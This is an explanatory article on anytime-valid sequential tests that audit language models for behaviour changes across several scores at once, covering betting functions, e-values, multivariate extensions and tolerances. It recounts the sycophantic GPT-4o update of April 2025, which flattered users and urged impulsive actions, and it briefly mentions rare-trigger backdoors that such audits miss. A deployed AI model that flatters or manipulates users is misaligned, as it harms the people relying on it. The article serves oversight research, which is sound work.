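# Detecting changes in several behaviours of a language model at once: multivariate sequential tests, tolerances and corrections for multiple testing

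## Testing for a change in one behaviour

Developers usually change a language model after releasing it. They fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples), rewrite its standing instructions or replace it with a new version. Any of these changes can unintentionally alter other behaviours, such as how toxic the answers are, how often the model refuses or how well it translates. Rerunning the full set of evaluations after every change is expensive. A cheaper check is a statistical test that compares the old and new models prompt by prompt and signals a change once their answers differ by more than chance would explain. This kind of test checks one behaviour, and tests for several behaviours at once build on it.

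OpenAI has described one such unwanted change. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the developers had wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes that went into the update, including a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have made the model sycophantic. Staff could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and they began a full rollback on Monday.

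OpenAI had offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, safety evaluations aimed mostly at malicious users, and a trial with a small number of real users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its own description of how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025). A statistical test alone could not have made up for the missing evaluation, because a test can find a shift only in something that somebody has decided to score. Once a score exists, statistics can help decide how many answers to collect and how large a difference should count.

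### Scores, models and errors

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) treat the problem as a hypothesis test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The test uses *behaviour scores*, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that a scoring function gives to a model's answers to prompts. For toxicity, they used Jigsaw's Perspective API, a classifier whose score one can read as the share of readers who would find the text toxic. The *baseline model* is the model whose behaviour somebody has examined and accepted, and the *current model* is the one being compared with it. Both models answer the same prompts, which yields two streams of scores. The auditor needs only the answers, not the models' internal parameters, so a regulator with ordinary paid access could run the test as well as the developer could.

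The *null hypothesis* is that the two models' scores follow the same distribution over the prompts in use. This requires more than equal averages, and the difference matters for safety. Richter and colleagues give the example of a normal and a Poisson distribution that both have mean 1 and variance 1, so comparing means and standard deviations would not distinguish them. If scores below zero count as unsafe, the Poisson distribution has no unsafe scores, while about 16 per cent of the normal distribution is unsafe (the paper gives 18).

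A test makes a *type-I error*, or false alarm, when it raises an alarm even though the null hypothesis is true. The auditor chooses an upper limit α for the probability of this error, commonly 0.05. A test can also fail to raise an alarm when the behaviour has changed. Its *power* is the probability that it does raise an alarm in that case.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Most ordinary tests produce a p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of data at least as extreme as those observed. An auditor who raises the alarm whenever p falls below 0.05 will raise a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time, provided that she fixes the number of prompts in advance and tests the data only once. But she has good reason to test early, because if the current model has become far more toxic, a hundred prompts may be enough to show it and she need not pay for four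 thousand.

Each look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. The p-value rises and falls as scores come in, and an auditor who stops the first time it drops below 0.05 gives it no chance to rise again. If she looked 100 times, each time at entirely new data, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Successive looks at accumulating data share most of their scores, so the actual probability is lower, but it is still high. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports a simulation of a two-group study with no effect and 100 looks at the data. Stopping when p was below 0.05 gave a false positive in 37.6 per cent of the runs, compared with 2.2 per cent for a procedure of the kind that the rest of this section develops.

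Richter and colleagues tried the same comparison on toxicity scores. They took three unmodified models and generated two sets of answers from each, using different random seeds. After every batch of 25 prompts, they applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. Over runs of up to 4,000 samples, this repeated testing gave false alarms in 8.3 per cent of runs for two of the models and in none for the third. Their own test gave 4.2, 0 and 0 per cent. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weaker evidence than the simulation because each figure comes from only 24 runs. A rate of 8.3 per cent is two false alarms and 4.2 per cent is one, and a test with a true error rate of exactly 5 per cent would produce two or more in 24 runs about a third of the time.

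One older remedy, often used in clinical trials, is to plan a few interim looks and set a stricter threshold at each. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 per cent as long as everyone follows the plan. Another is to fix the sample size in advance and test only once it is reached, but to choose that size sensibly, an auditor would have to guess the size and shape of a change she has not yet seen. A test that lets her look after every prompt, without a schedule or sample size set in advance, would suit her better.

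### The test as a series of bets

*Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) proposes measuring the evidence against a hypothesis by how much money an imaginary bettor, starting with one unit, makes by betting against it. If the null hypothesis is true, the odds are fair and no strategy can be expected to make a profit, so a large profit is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

In *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (DAVT), Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2024) train one neural network to choose both what to bet on and how much to stake. An earlier betting test by Shekhar and Ramdas used a separate rule for each. Richter and colleagues applied DAVT to language models. The network is the *betting function* φ, which maps a score to a number between −q and q, where q is a bound below 1/2.

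1. Send a new prompt to both models and score the answers. Call the baseline model's score b and the current model's score b′.
2. Compute the betting factor S = 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′), with φ exactly as it stood before this prompt.
3. Multiply the bettor's wealth W by S.
4. If W has reached 1/α, stop and raise the alarm. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20.
5. Otherwise add the two scores to the stored data, retrain φ on all the data so far, and return to step 1.

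After t rounds, the wealth is the product of all the betting factors, Wₜ = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₜ. A later section describes a version that tolerates small changes by dividing each factor by a constant. The auditor may also work in batches, keeping φ fixed within each batch and multiplying the wealth by the factors of all the batch's pairs.

The bound on φ prevents the bettor from going bankrupt. Since φ(b) and φ(b′) both lie between −q and q, the factor S lies between 1 − 2q and 1 + 2q, so it is always positive with q below 1/2. With q = 0.4, for example, the bettor can lose or gain at most 80 per cent of her money in one round. If her wealth reached zero, it would stay there however strong the later evidence was.

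Retraining means choosing the φ that maximises the sum of log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) over all earlier pairs, which is the φ that would have made the most money on past data. The logarithm is there because wealth grows by multiplication, so its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factors and not on their plain average. A bettor who looked only at the plain average would stake too much and lose in a few bad rounds what she had won in many good ones. Pandeva and colleagues also require that the class of permitted functions contain, along with any φ, every scaled version cφ with c between −1 and 1, so that the bettor can shrink a bet that is too large or reverse one that points the wrong way. They show that, under this condition, some function in the class has a positive expected logarithmic growth exactly when some function in the class has a different mean under the two score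 distributions.

In an invented example of a few rounds, φ starts at zero everywhere, so the first bet stakes nothing. Training on the first pair gives φ(s) = 0.4 × (1 − 2s), which is 0.4 at a score of 0 and −0.4 at a score of 1, and later retraining leaves φ unchanged. From the second round on, the factor is therefore 1 + 0.8 × (b′ − b), which amounts to a bet that the current model is the more toxic of the two.

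| Round | Baseline score b | Current score b′ | Factor S | Wealth W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 2.15 |

In round 3 the baseline model gave the more toxic answer, and the bettor lost a fifth of her wealth. Over the four rounds with a real stake, she slightly more than doubled her wealth. At that pace it would pass 20 after 16 such rounds, and the auditor would raise the alarm.

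### Why false alarms stay rare

If the two models were the same, the scores 0.05 and 0.80 in round 4 would have been just as likely to come the other way round, with the baseline model giving the toxic answer. In that order the factor would have been 0.40 instead of 1.60. The two factors average 1, so the bet would have been fair.

The function φ is fixed before round t, because the auditor trained it only on earlier scores. If b and b′ have the same distribution, then φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same expected value, so they cancel and the expected value of S, given everything that has happened so far, is 1. This holds even though the two scores in a round share a prompt and so tend to rise and fall together, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values whether or not the terms are independent. The bettor's expected wealth after a round therefore equals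 her wealth before it. Since she started with 1, her expected wealth is 1 after every round.

This works only if the auditor bets on each pair of scores before retraining φ on it. Otherwise, the network could fit the noise in the pair, and the auditor could win money even if the behaviour had not changed.

A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale. Pandeva and colleagues base their control of false alarms on this property in the 2023 preprint of their paper. Richter and colleagues instead treat the wealth so far and the next betting factor as independent, which is not quite right, because φ was learned from the same scores that produced the wealth. Their conclusion still holds, because the argument that conditions on the past does not require independence.

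An *e-value* is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The bettor's wealth after 50 rounds, for example, is an e-value. An *e-process* is a running e-value that stays valid whenever one stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data. Richter and colleagues define an e-process by requiring only that the expected value be at most 1 at each fixed time, which is too weak. For example, a process could pick one of the next 20 days at random, take the value 20 on that day and 0 on all the others. Its expected value on any given day is 20 × 1/20 = 1, but it is certain to reach 20 at some point, so an auditor who checked it daily and raised an alarm at 20 would always raise a false alarm. The bettor's wealth cannot behave like this because it is a martingale.

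The auditor wants a bound on the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 if nothing has changed. Suppose the bettor stops betting as soon as she has at least 20 units, and keeps the money. Betting nothing is also a fair bet, so her expected wealth is still 1 at any later date. Let p be the probability that she has reached 20 by that date. With probability p she holds at least 20 units, and otherwise her wealth is at least 0, so her expected wealth is at least 20p. Therefore 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 1/20. This is true for any date, so the bound holds however long the test runs. The result is called *Ville's inequality*, after the French mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. In general, if nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

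So the auditor may look after every prompt, stop when she likes, or run another thousand prompts because the first thousand were inconclusive. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues survey a family of methods with this property, called *anytime-valid*, in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. In practice the false-alarm rate often falls below the ceiling, because when nothing has changed, most bettors slowly lose their money while a lucky few keep the average wealth at 1. For example, a win that multiplies wealth by 1.60 followed by a loss that multiplies it by 0.40 leaves 0.64 of the original stake. This fits the false-alarm rate of 2.2 per cent that Patra and Jha found with a ceiling of 5 per cent.

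### What the guarantee costs

The bound on false alarms does not depend on how good φ is. A badly trained network misses changes, but it raises no more false alarms than α allows. One can therefore experiment freely with the network's design, as long as each version bets only on data it has not yet been trained on. Richter and colleagues used a small, plain multi-layer perceptron.

Power does depend on φ. Pandeva and colleagues prove that if the distributions differ and training goes well enough, the wealth reaches 1/α with probability 1, so the test eventually raises an alarm. The training condition is mild, since the expected logarithmic growth per round can even shrink towards zero, as long as it does so more slowly than a constant times √(log t / t). But the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of prompts, and an auditor can pay for only so many. If she runs out when the wealth is only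 6, the test has raised no alarm, but she hasn't shown that the model is unchanged.

As Patra and Jha note, an anytime-valid test cannot be more powerful at a sample size fixed in advance than the best test designed for that size alone, and in practice it is less powerful. The loss depends on the betting strategy and how well it suits the true change. Someone who knows that she will collect exactly 2,000 answers and look once should probably use a classical test. For an auditor who does not know how large the change is, the sequential test has the advantage of ending early when the change is large. In the experiments of Richter and colleagues, a few hundred prompts were often enough.

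The choice of prompts also limits the test. The null hypothesis is about scores on the prompts used, so a model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger phrase will look unchanged if none of the prompts contain it. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find such backdoors.

Some users will find the exact test too sensitive. With enough prompts it can detect a difference of no practical importance, and it detects improvements as readily as deteriorations, so auditors may want a tolerance. The test also assumes that both models stay fixed during monitoring. If the current model changes halfway through, the bettor may already have lost most of her money on fair bets, and she must win it back before the test can raise an alarm. Detecting a change at an unknown time therefore needs a different statistic.

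## From one score to a vector of scores

An auditor who worries about toxicity usually worries about refusals and accuracy too, and one round of fine-tuning can change all of them. She can score every answer once for each behaviour. With d scoring functions B₁, …, B_d, each answer has a *score vector*, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. An answer that is slightly toxic, does not refuse and is mostly correct might have the vector (0.1, 0, 0.8). In an appendix, Richter and colleagues explain that to handle such vectors, the exact test, which tolerates no change, only needs a betting function φ that takes d numbers instead of one.

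The rest of the test stays the same, except that the neural network has a wider input layer. The betting factor is still 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′), where b and b′ are now the score vectors of the two models' answers.

The bound on false alarms still holds for a vector of scores because its proof does not depend on the number of behaviours. The proof requires only that φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same mean when nothing has changed, which is true whether b is one score, a list of fifty scores or an image.

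The test compares one wealth with one threshold, so an auditor who puts 20 behaviours into the vector needs no correction for their number. The scores may depend on each other in any way, and the auditor does not have to model the dependence. For example, a refusal is rarely a good translation. The scoring functions do not need a common scale either. Richter and colleagues note that a one-to-one distortion of a score does no harm if φ can learn to undo it, so a strict toxicity classifier and a lenient refusal classifier can contribute to the same vector.

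### Prompts on which every behaviour can appear

Richter and colleagues' one condition for the extension is that the auditor has a single set of prompts on which every behaviour has some chance of appearing. This condition affects the test's power but not its false alarm rate. If no prompt asks for a translation, the translation score is the same constant for both models, so the test cannot detect a change in how they translate.

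Their two case studies show why such a set may be hard to find. They tested toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that a model continues, and translation with 67,975 English–French and English–Spanish prompts from a different collection. An auditor who wanted to test both behaviours jointly would have to mix prompts from the two collections.

Mixing different kinds of prompt can make a change slower to detect. Suppose that one prompt in ten asks for a translation and that only translation quality has changed. On the other nine, the best φ gives both answers the same value, so the factor is 1 and the wealth does not change. Log wealth then grows on average a tenth as fast as it would on translation prompts alone, so the auditor needs about ten times as many prompts. The test will eventually raise an alarm if translation prompts have any chance of appearing, however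 small, but it may need more prompts than she can send.

The sketch also does not specify what the auditor should enter when a score does not apply. She could enter a fixed value such as 0 and add a coordinate to the vector that is 1 if the score applies and 0 if it does not. As long as she follows the same rule for both models, equal distributions stay equal and the bound on false alarms holds. Without the extra coordinate, the bound would still hold, but the test would lose power because φ could not distinguish a terrible translation from an answer to a prompt that did not ask for one.

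She needs more care when the answer, not the prompt, determines whether a score applies. A model that refuses a mathematics question, for example, has no accuracy score on it. Suppose the current model has started to refuse all the hard questions. If she discards every prompt that either model refused, only the easy questions remain, and both models do equally well on those, so the change disappears from the data. If she instead keeps the pair and marks the accuracy score as missing, she can use φ to bet on which scores are missing.

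### A change that no single behaviour shows

The null hypothesis of the vector test is that both models have the same *joint distribution* of scores, which gives the probability of every combination. The distribution of a single behaviour's score is called its *marginal distribution*. If the joint distributions are equal, so are the marginal ones, but the converse is false.

A hypothetical baseline model refuses 10 per cent of prompts and, independently, insults the user in 10 per cent of its answers. The current model refuses and insults at the same rates, but it now insults the user every time it refuses and never otherwise.

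| Answer | Baseline model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither refuses nor insults | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Refuses only | 0.09 | 0 |
| Insults only | 0.09 | 0 |
| Refuses and insults | 0.01 | 0.10 |

An auditor who tested refusals and insults separately would have no difference to find in either, however many prompts she used. But anyone whose request the current model refuses would notice the change immediately.

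The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Here the difference is largest for the event "exactly one of the two behaviours occurs", which has probability 0.18 under the baseline model and 0 under the current one, so the distance is 0.18.

Suppose that the bettor already knows this and that q is 0.4. She sets φ to 0.4 for answers with exactly one of the behaviours and to −0.4 for all others. The current model never shows exactly one, so φ(b′) is always −0.4. The baseline model shows exactly one in 18 per cent of rounds, and in those rounds her wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8. In every other round the factor is 1, so she never loses money. Her log wealth grows on average by 0.18 × ln 1.8, or about 0.106, per pair. To raise the alarm at α = 0.05, she needs a log wealth of ln 20, or about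 3.00, which takes about 29 pairs at that rate.

That figure is slightly too low, because her wealth moves in jumps. Five wins bring it to 1.8⁵, or 18.9, just short of 20. She needs a sixth, and six wins take an average of 6/0.18, or about 33 pairs.

To detect this change, φ must take both scores as input and be able to model how they interact. If φ only adds separate contributions, so that φ(b) = f(b₁) + g(b₂), its mean depends only on the marginal distributions. Those are equal here, so the bettor can expect no profit. A linear φ would therefore miss the change, while a network with a hidden layer, like the one Richter and colleagues used, can represent the interaction.

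Some auditors will not want this alarm. A regulator who certified a model on its refusal rate and insult rate separately may not regard a new link between the two as a change in anything she certified. The alarm would be statistically correct, but separate tests would answer her question better. I expect most developers would want to know about the new link.

### How other sequential tests handle vectors

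Many tests for a single score do not carry over to vectors. A sequential Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for instance, compares the shares of scores that fall below each threshold, so it needs scores that can be ordered, and vectors such as (0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.1) have no natural order. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, give this as a reason for building a test differently.

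Their bettor uses a *kernel*, a formula for how similar two vectors are. For each new vector, she takes its average similarity to the baseline model's past vectors and subtracts its average similarity to the current model's. Rescaling the result gives a function g between −1/2 and 1/2, which is high where the baseline model's answers are more common and low where the current model's are. A separate rule sets the stake λ, which starts at 0 and never exceeds half of her wealth, and the betting factor is 1 + λ(g(b) − g(b′)). The auditor trains no network, but she has to choose the kernel. Shekhar and Ramdas state that in many practical cases the expected number of pairs is of the order of σ² log(1/(αΔ))/Δ², where Δ is the largest difference between the two models in the mean of any permitted g, and σ² is the largest variance of g(b) − g(b′). Halving Δ therefore roughly quadruples the number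 of pairs.

Lhéritier and Cazals (2018) turned two-sample testing into a problem of guessing which sample each observation came from. *Advanced Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to two-sample tests that need few labels, presents their statistic as a likelihood ratio with learned probabilities. An auditor could toss a fair coin for each prompt to decide which model answers. A classifier trained on earlier answers then uses the score vector to estimate the probability that each model gave the answer. If the classifier gave the correct model a probability of 0.7, the bettor multiplies her wealth by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. If the probability was only 0.3, she multiplies it by 0.6. When the models do not differ, the score vector carries no information about the coin toss, and the factor averages 1.

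If both models answer, the two factors multiply to 4η(b)(1 − η(b′)), where η is the estimated probability that a vector came from the baseline model. *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that if the two answers in a pair are independent, this product bet with the ideal η grows as fast as any valid test can. The best rate is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average. For the refusals and insults above, this rate is 0.170 per pair, so the test needs about 18 pairs instead of 29.

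The product bet is riskier when both models answer the same prompt. Ramdas gives a counterexample in which the pair of scores is (0, 1) or (1, 0), each with probability 1/2. This happens if the baseline model is toxic on one half of the prompts and the current model is toxic on the other half. The two toxicity distributions are equal over all prompts, so the null hypothesis is true, yet the expected wealth doubles in every round for one choice of η. The factor 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) still averages 1. Shekhar and Ramdas likewise allow the two observations in a pair to share a source, such as a prompt, provided that swapping them makes no difference under the null hypothesis.

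This protection need not require many more pairs. Among tests that remain valid for all such swappable pairs, the best possible rate in the example is 0.158, which corresponds to about 19 pairs. Most of the gap between 18 and 29 pairs therefore comes from the form of the bet and the limit on φ. Raising q from 0.4 to nearly 0.5 would reduce the 29 pairs to about 24.

Podkopaev and Ramdas kept the classifier but let the bettor stake only part of her wealth. According to Pandeva and colleagues, the bettor in Lhéritier and Cazals's method stakes all her wealth on every bet, which makes it fluctuate more, and learning how much to stake reduces the fluctuation. In the method Pandeva and colleagues propose, the network sets the stake.

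### Experiments in two, ten and 784 dimensions

Richter and colleagues support the extension to vectors by citing experiments in which Pandeva and colleagues compared these methods on multidimensional data. Pandeva and colleagues ran each test 100 times at α = 0.05 and plotted how often it had rejected the null hypothesis by each sample size. The baselines were the two classifier-based betting tests and two conventional tests that compute a p-value from a single batch, one using a classifier and the other a kernel. All the tests that learn from data used the same network architecture.

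The two-dimensional data came from two distributions. Each was a grid of nine overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and only the clusters' variances differed between the two. With batches of 90, Pandeva and colleagues' method and Lhéritier and Cazals's test did best, followed by Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. All three stopped at sample sizes well within the range where the conventional tests were still gaining power. When Pandeva and colleagues shrank the hidden layers from 30 units to 10, the ranking stayed much the same, but every method needed twice as many samples to reach full power.

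They also tried a network that takes both members of a pair as joint input and uses the factor 1 + g(b, b′) − g(b′, b). It did poorly when the two members were independent and improved as the correlation between them rose. Two answers to the same prompt often have correlated scores, so this version may suit an audit better than it suited the original data.

The ten-dimensional experiment resembles an audit more closely. ResNet50, an image classifier, gives each picture ten numbers, one for each category. Pandeva and colleagues compared its outputs on original pictures with its outputs on copies they had altered slightly to mislead it, in batches of 64. Each pair of outputs had a common source, like two answers to the same prompt. Their method had more power than the other betting tests until it rejected the null hypothesis in about 60 per cent of runs, but the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas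 reached full power first. The conventional classifier test had more power than all of them on small samples, but lost this advantage as the samples grew.

Their highest-dimensional experiment used images of handwritten sixes and nines, each 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. They mixed the digits in different proportions in the two samples and tested whether the samples had the same distribution under each of four rotations. With batches of 16, the false alarm rate stayed below the limit when the proportions were equal, and power was higher for a 30:70 mixture than for a 40:60 one. They compared their method with four conventional tests, one per rotation, each run at a quarter of the permitted error rate (a Bonferroni correction). These tests had little power, which Pandeva and colleagues attribute to the correction. But the conventional tests also used four trained networks instead of one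 and took their p-values from single batches, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in power came from the correction.

These results make it plausible that φ can learn from a vector of behaviour scores. They do not show how much more data each added dimension requires, because the three datasets differ in much more than dimension. Pandeva and colleagues generally chose training settings that made the tests stop early, so an auditor who has not tuned these settings will probably need more data.

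### What extra behaviours cost

The bettor who needed 29 pairs knew in advance which combinations to bet on. In practice, φ has to learn them, and their number grows with the number of behaviours in the vector. Ramdas gives an exact bound for a simple learner that uses the product bet. The learner sorts the vectors into K cells and counts how many in each cell came from each model. After m pairs, its log wealth is at most K × ln(1 + 2m/K) below that of the best fixed classifier on those cells.

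With yes/no behaviours, each combination can be a cell, so d behaviours give 2^d cells. If the auditor extends the example with behaviours that have not changed and are independent of refusals and insults, the best possible growth remains 0.170 per pair, and a bettor who knew what to look for would still need about 18 pairs. However, the bound for the learner quickly gets worse as behaviours are added.

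| Behaviours in the vector | Cells | Pairs until the bound guarantees an average log wealth of ln 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 114 |
| 5 | 32 | 746 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 23,000 |

These are worst-case figures for a learner that treats every combination as unrelated to the others. Such a learner will often do better, since many combinations of rare behaviours hardly ever occur. A neural network can also apply what it has learned about one combination to similar ones, so it may need many fewer prompts. However, no comparable bound covers the networks that Richter and colleagues used.

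A kernel bettor does not count cells, but unchanged behaviours weaken her signal in another way. With the common Gaussian kernel, the similarity of two score vectors is the product of their similarities on each behaviour. Each unchanged behaviour that is independent of the rest therefore multiplies the squared distance between the two models by the average similarity of two of its scores, which is below 1. If that average is 0.9, ten such behaviours reduce the squared distance to 35 per cent of its original value. By the formula of Shekhar and Ramdas, the auditor would then need roughly three times as many pairs, if the variance of the bets stayed the same.

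Richter and colleagues observed a milder version of the problem when testing a single score. As they added more random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more samples, though the detection rates eventually settled at the same level as without noise. An unchanged behaviour also acts as noise in the bet, but it enters as a separate input, which φ can learn to ignore.

An auditor can shorten the vector by summarising several scores in one, but the summary can hide a change. If toxicity rises by 0.1 in every answer and the refusal score falls by 0.1, their average stays the same. Ramdas shows that a fixed summary preserves all the evidence only if it keeps everything in the vector that helps to tell which model produced the vector. The auditor seldom knows before the test which information that is.

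Even when a joint test succeeds, she learns only that something about the vector has changed. φ turns all d scores into one number, so she needs further tests to find which behaviour caused the alarm. With the refusals and insults, she would find nothing by testing each score separately, because the only change was in how often the two occurred together.

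## One tolerance for all behaviours together

The exact test raises an alarm for any difference it can detect, and a longer score vector can differ in more ways. An auditor who cares only about larger changes must choose how large a difference to tolerate. Richter and colleagues let her set this with a single number ε, the *global tolerance*, which limits how far apart the joint distributions of the two models' score vectors may be.

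### A distance made of bets

For any betting function φ, the average of φ over the baseline model's score vectors minus its average over the current model's is the bettor's expected profit per round, as a share of her wealth. The *neural net distance* between the two distributions P and P′ is the largest profit that any φ in a permitted class Φ can achieve:

D(P, P′) = sup { E[φ(b)] − E[φ(b′)] : φ in Φ }

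The class is the same as before, and its functions take values between −q and q. The new null hypothesis is D(P, P′) ≤ ε.

Suppose a baseline model refuses 30 per cent of prompts and the current model refuses 40 per cent, with q = 0.4. The best φ is −0.4 for a refusal and 0.4 for any other answer. Its average is 0.16 under the baseline model and 0.08 under the current one, so the distance is 0.08. For the earlier example of a model that insults users exactly when it refuses them, the best φ is the one given in that example, and the distance is 0.144.

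### Dividing each bet by a constant

If the models may differ by up to ε, the old bet is no longer fair, because a permitted difference already gives the bettor an edge. Richter and colleagues remove the edge by dividing every betting factor by a constant:

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The proof that S is an e-value takes five steps.

1. The auditor trained φ on earlier rounds only, so given the past, φ is a fixed function.
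2. The expected value of the numerator is therefore 1 + E[φ(b)] − E[φ(b′)].
3. Since φ belongs to Φ, and D is the largest difference for any function in Φ, this is at most 1 + D.
4. Under the null hypothesis D is at most ε, so the numerator averages at most 1 + ε.
5. For every ε, 1 + ε is at most exp(ε). The expected value of S is therefore at most 1.

The bettor's expected wealth can now fall from round to round but cannot rise. This is enough for Ville's inequality to hold, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is still at most α.

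As with the exact test, the proof uses only the numbers φ(b) and φ(b′), so it holds for any number of behaviours, as Richter and colleagues point out when they extend the tolerance test to vectors. Training also stays the same, because dividing by exp(ε) subtracts the same ε from the logarithm of every factor, so the same φ is best with or without a tolerance.

With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, the log wealth of the bettor who knows about the link between refusals and insults grows by 0.106 − 0.05, or 0.056, per pair. At that pace she needs about 54 pairs instead of 29. If the model hasn't changed, the tolerance still reduces her wealth on every pair, and she has no expected winnings to offset it. With ε = 0.02, her expected wealth after 500 pairs is exp(−10), or about 0.00005, so a false alarm will almost always come early or not at all.

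Step 5 is slightly more conservative than necessary, because dividing by 1 + ε would also produce an e-value and would leave the bettor with more wealth. At ε = 0.076, the largest tolerance that Richter and colleagues used, the difference is about 0.3 per cent per pair, which compounds to a factor of nearly 16 over 1,000 pairs.

### What the distance counts

If Φ contains every function with values between −q and q, the best φ equals q wherever the baseline model is the more likely source of a score vector and −q everywhere else. The neural net distance then equals 2q times the total variation distance, or 0.8 times it when q = 0.4. The two examples above fit this formula, with total variation distances of 0.10 and 0.18.

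Total variation measures how much probability has moved, regardless of where it moved from or to. The distance is the same whether a tenth of all answers go from a toxicity of 0.10 to 0.90, from 0.90 to 0.10 (an improvement), or from 0.10 to 0.11 (a change hardly anyone would notice). When several behaviours are tested together as a vector, a tenth of the answers turning into clumsy translations counts as much as a tenth turning into threats. An auditor who minds some of these changes more than others cannot express that through ε.

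With a real network, the distance depends more on the size of a shift. For a move between 0.10 and 0.11 to produce the full 0.08, φ would have to jump from one extreme to the other within that gap, which a small network trained on a few hundred scores will rarely do. In seven variants of Meta's Llama3-8B, Richter and colleagues found that the neural net distance from the original broadly rose with average toxicity and with the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far scores move. This is some evidence that the neural net distance reflects the size of a shift, but not that it distinguishes improvement from deterioration, because fine-tuning had made the models more toxic and the comparison contained no large improvement.

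The distance depends on the class of networks, so auditors who use different classes can measure different distances for the same change. With a network that has no hidden layer, the distance is zero between the two models whose refusals and insults are linked in different ways, so that change would be within even the strictest tolerance. The meaning of a tolerance therefore depends on the architecture and the value of q with which it was chosen.

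The change that ε permits in each behaviour also depends on the mix of prompts. If only one prompt in ten asks for a translation and only translation has changed, the distance over all prompts is a tenth of the distance on translation prompts alone. The same ε then permits a change in translation ten times as large as it would if every prompt asked for a translation. With one ε for a vector of behaviours, an auditor therefore tolerates more change in the behaviours with fewer prompts, perhaps without meaning to.

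### From the whole vector to a single behaviour

A global tolerance protects each behaviour separately if Φ includes functions that depend on only one score. A network can represent such a function by giving the other inputs a weight of zero. The distance for behaviour j alone is then a maximum over some of the functions in Φ, so it cannot exceed the joint distance, which is a maximum over all of them. If the joint distance is at most ε, no single behaviour has moved by more than ε.

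Small distances for individual behaviours do not guarantee a small joint distance. Refusals and insults each had a distance of zero in the linked model, yet their joint distance was 0.144. Small changes also add up. If ten independent behaviours each appear in 10 per cent of the baseline model's answers and 12 per cent of the current model's, then with q = 0.4 each has a distance of 0.016 by itself, but the joint distance is about 0.062.

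If the auditor would accept all ten of these changes, she has to set ε to at least 0.062, or the test will treat them as a breach. But this tolerance applies to the vector as a whole, so a single behaviour can use all of it. Insults alone could rise from 10 per cent to nearly 18 per cent, with the other nine behaviours unchanged, and the null hypothesis would still be true. Setting ε to 0.016 would prevent this, but it would also rule out the ten small changes that she was willing to accept.

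Adding scores to the vector makes a tolerance ε chosen for one score stricter, because each new coordinate either increases the joint distance or leaves it unchanged, while ε stays fixed. Each added behaviour would therefore require a new choice of ε.

### Choosing ε from a change one already accepts

Few people know how large a neural net distance they would tolerate, so Richter and colleagues measure the distance produced by a familiar change and use it as a reference for setting the tolerance.

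| Reference change | Behaviour | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B with other sampling settings | Toxicity | 0.0038 |
| Llama3-8B with worked examples in the prompt | Translation | 0.0072 |
| Llama3-70B with worked examples in the prompt | Translation | 0.0604 |
| Llama3-8B retrained to refuse less | Toxicity | 0.076 |

The other sampling settings raised the temperature, which controls how randomly words are chosen, from 0.7 to 1.2. They also allowed longer answers and restricted the choice to a smaller set of likely words. This gave a strict tolerance for toxicity, suited to an auditor who accepts no change larger than such settings cause. The model retrained to refuse less gave the most lenient tolerance tried. For translation, the tolerance was meant for a hypothetical developer who wants to be told only about changes larger than better prompting would cause.

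The two translation figures show that the tolerance depends heavily on which model is used to set it. Richter and colleagues scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Worked examples raised the smaller model's average from 0.168 to 0.177, but they raised the larger model's from 0.079 to 0.121, an increase of about half. A developer who set her tolerance from the larger model would be choosing to ignore changes of that size. The test then compared Llama3-70B with Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model with an average of 0.123, and, as expected given the tolerance, raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 samples.

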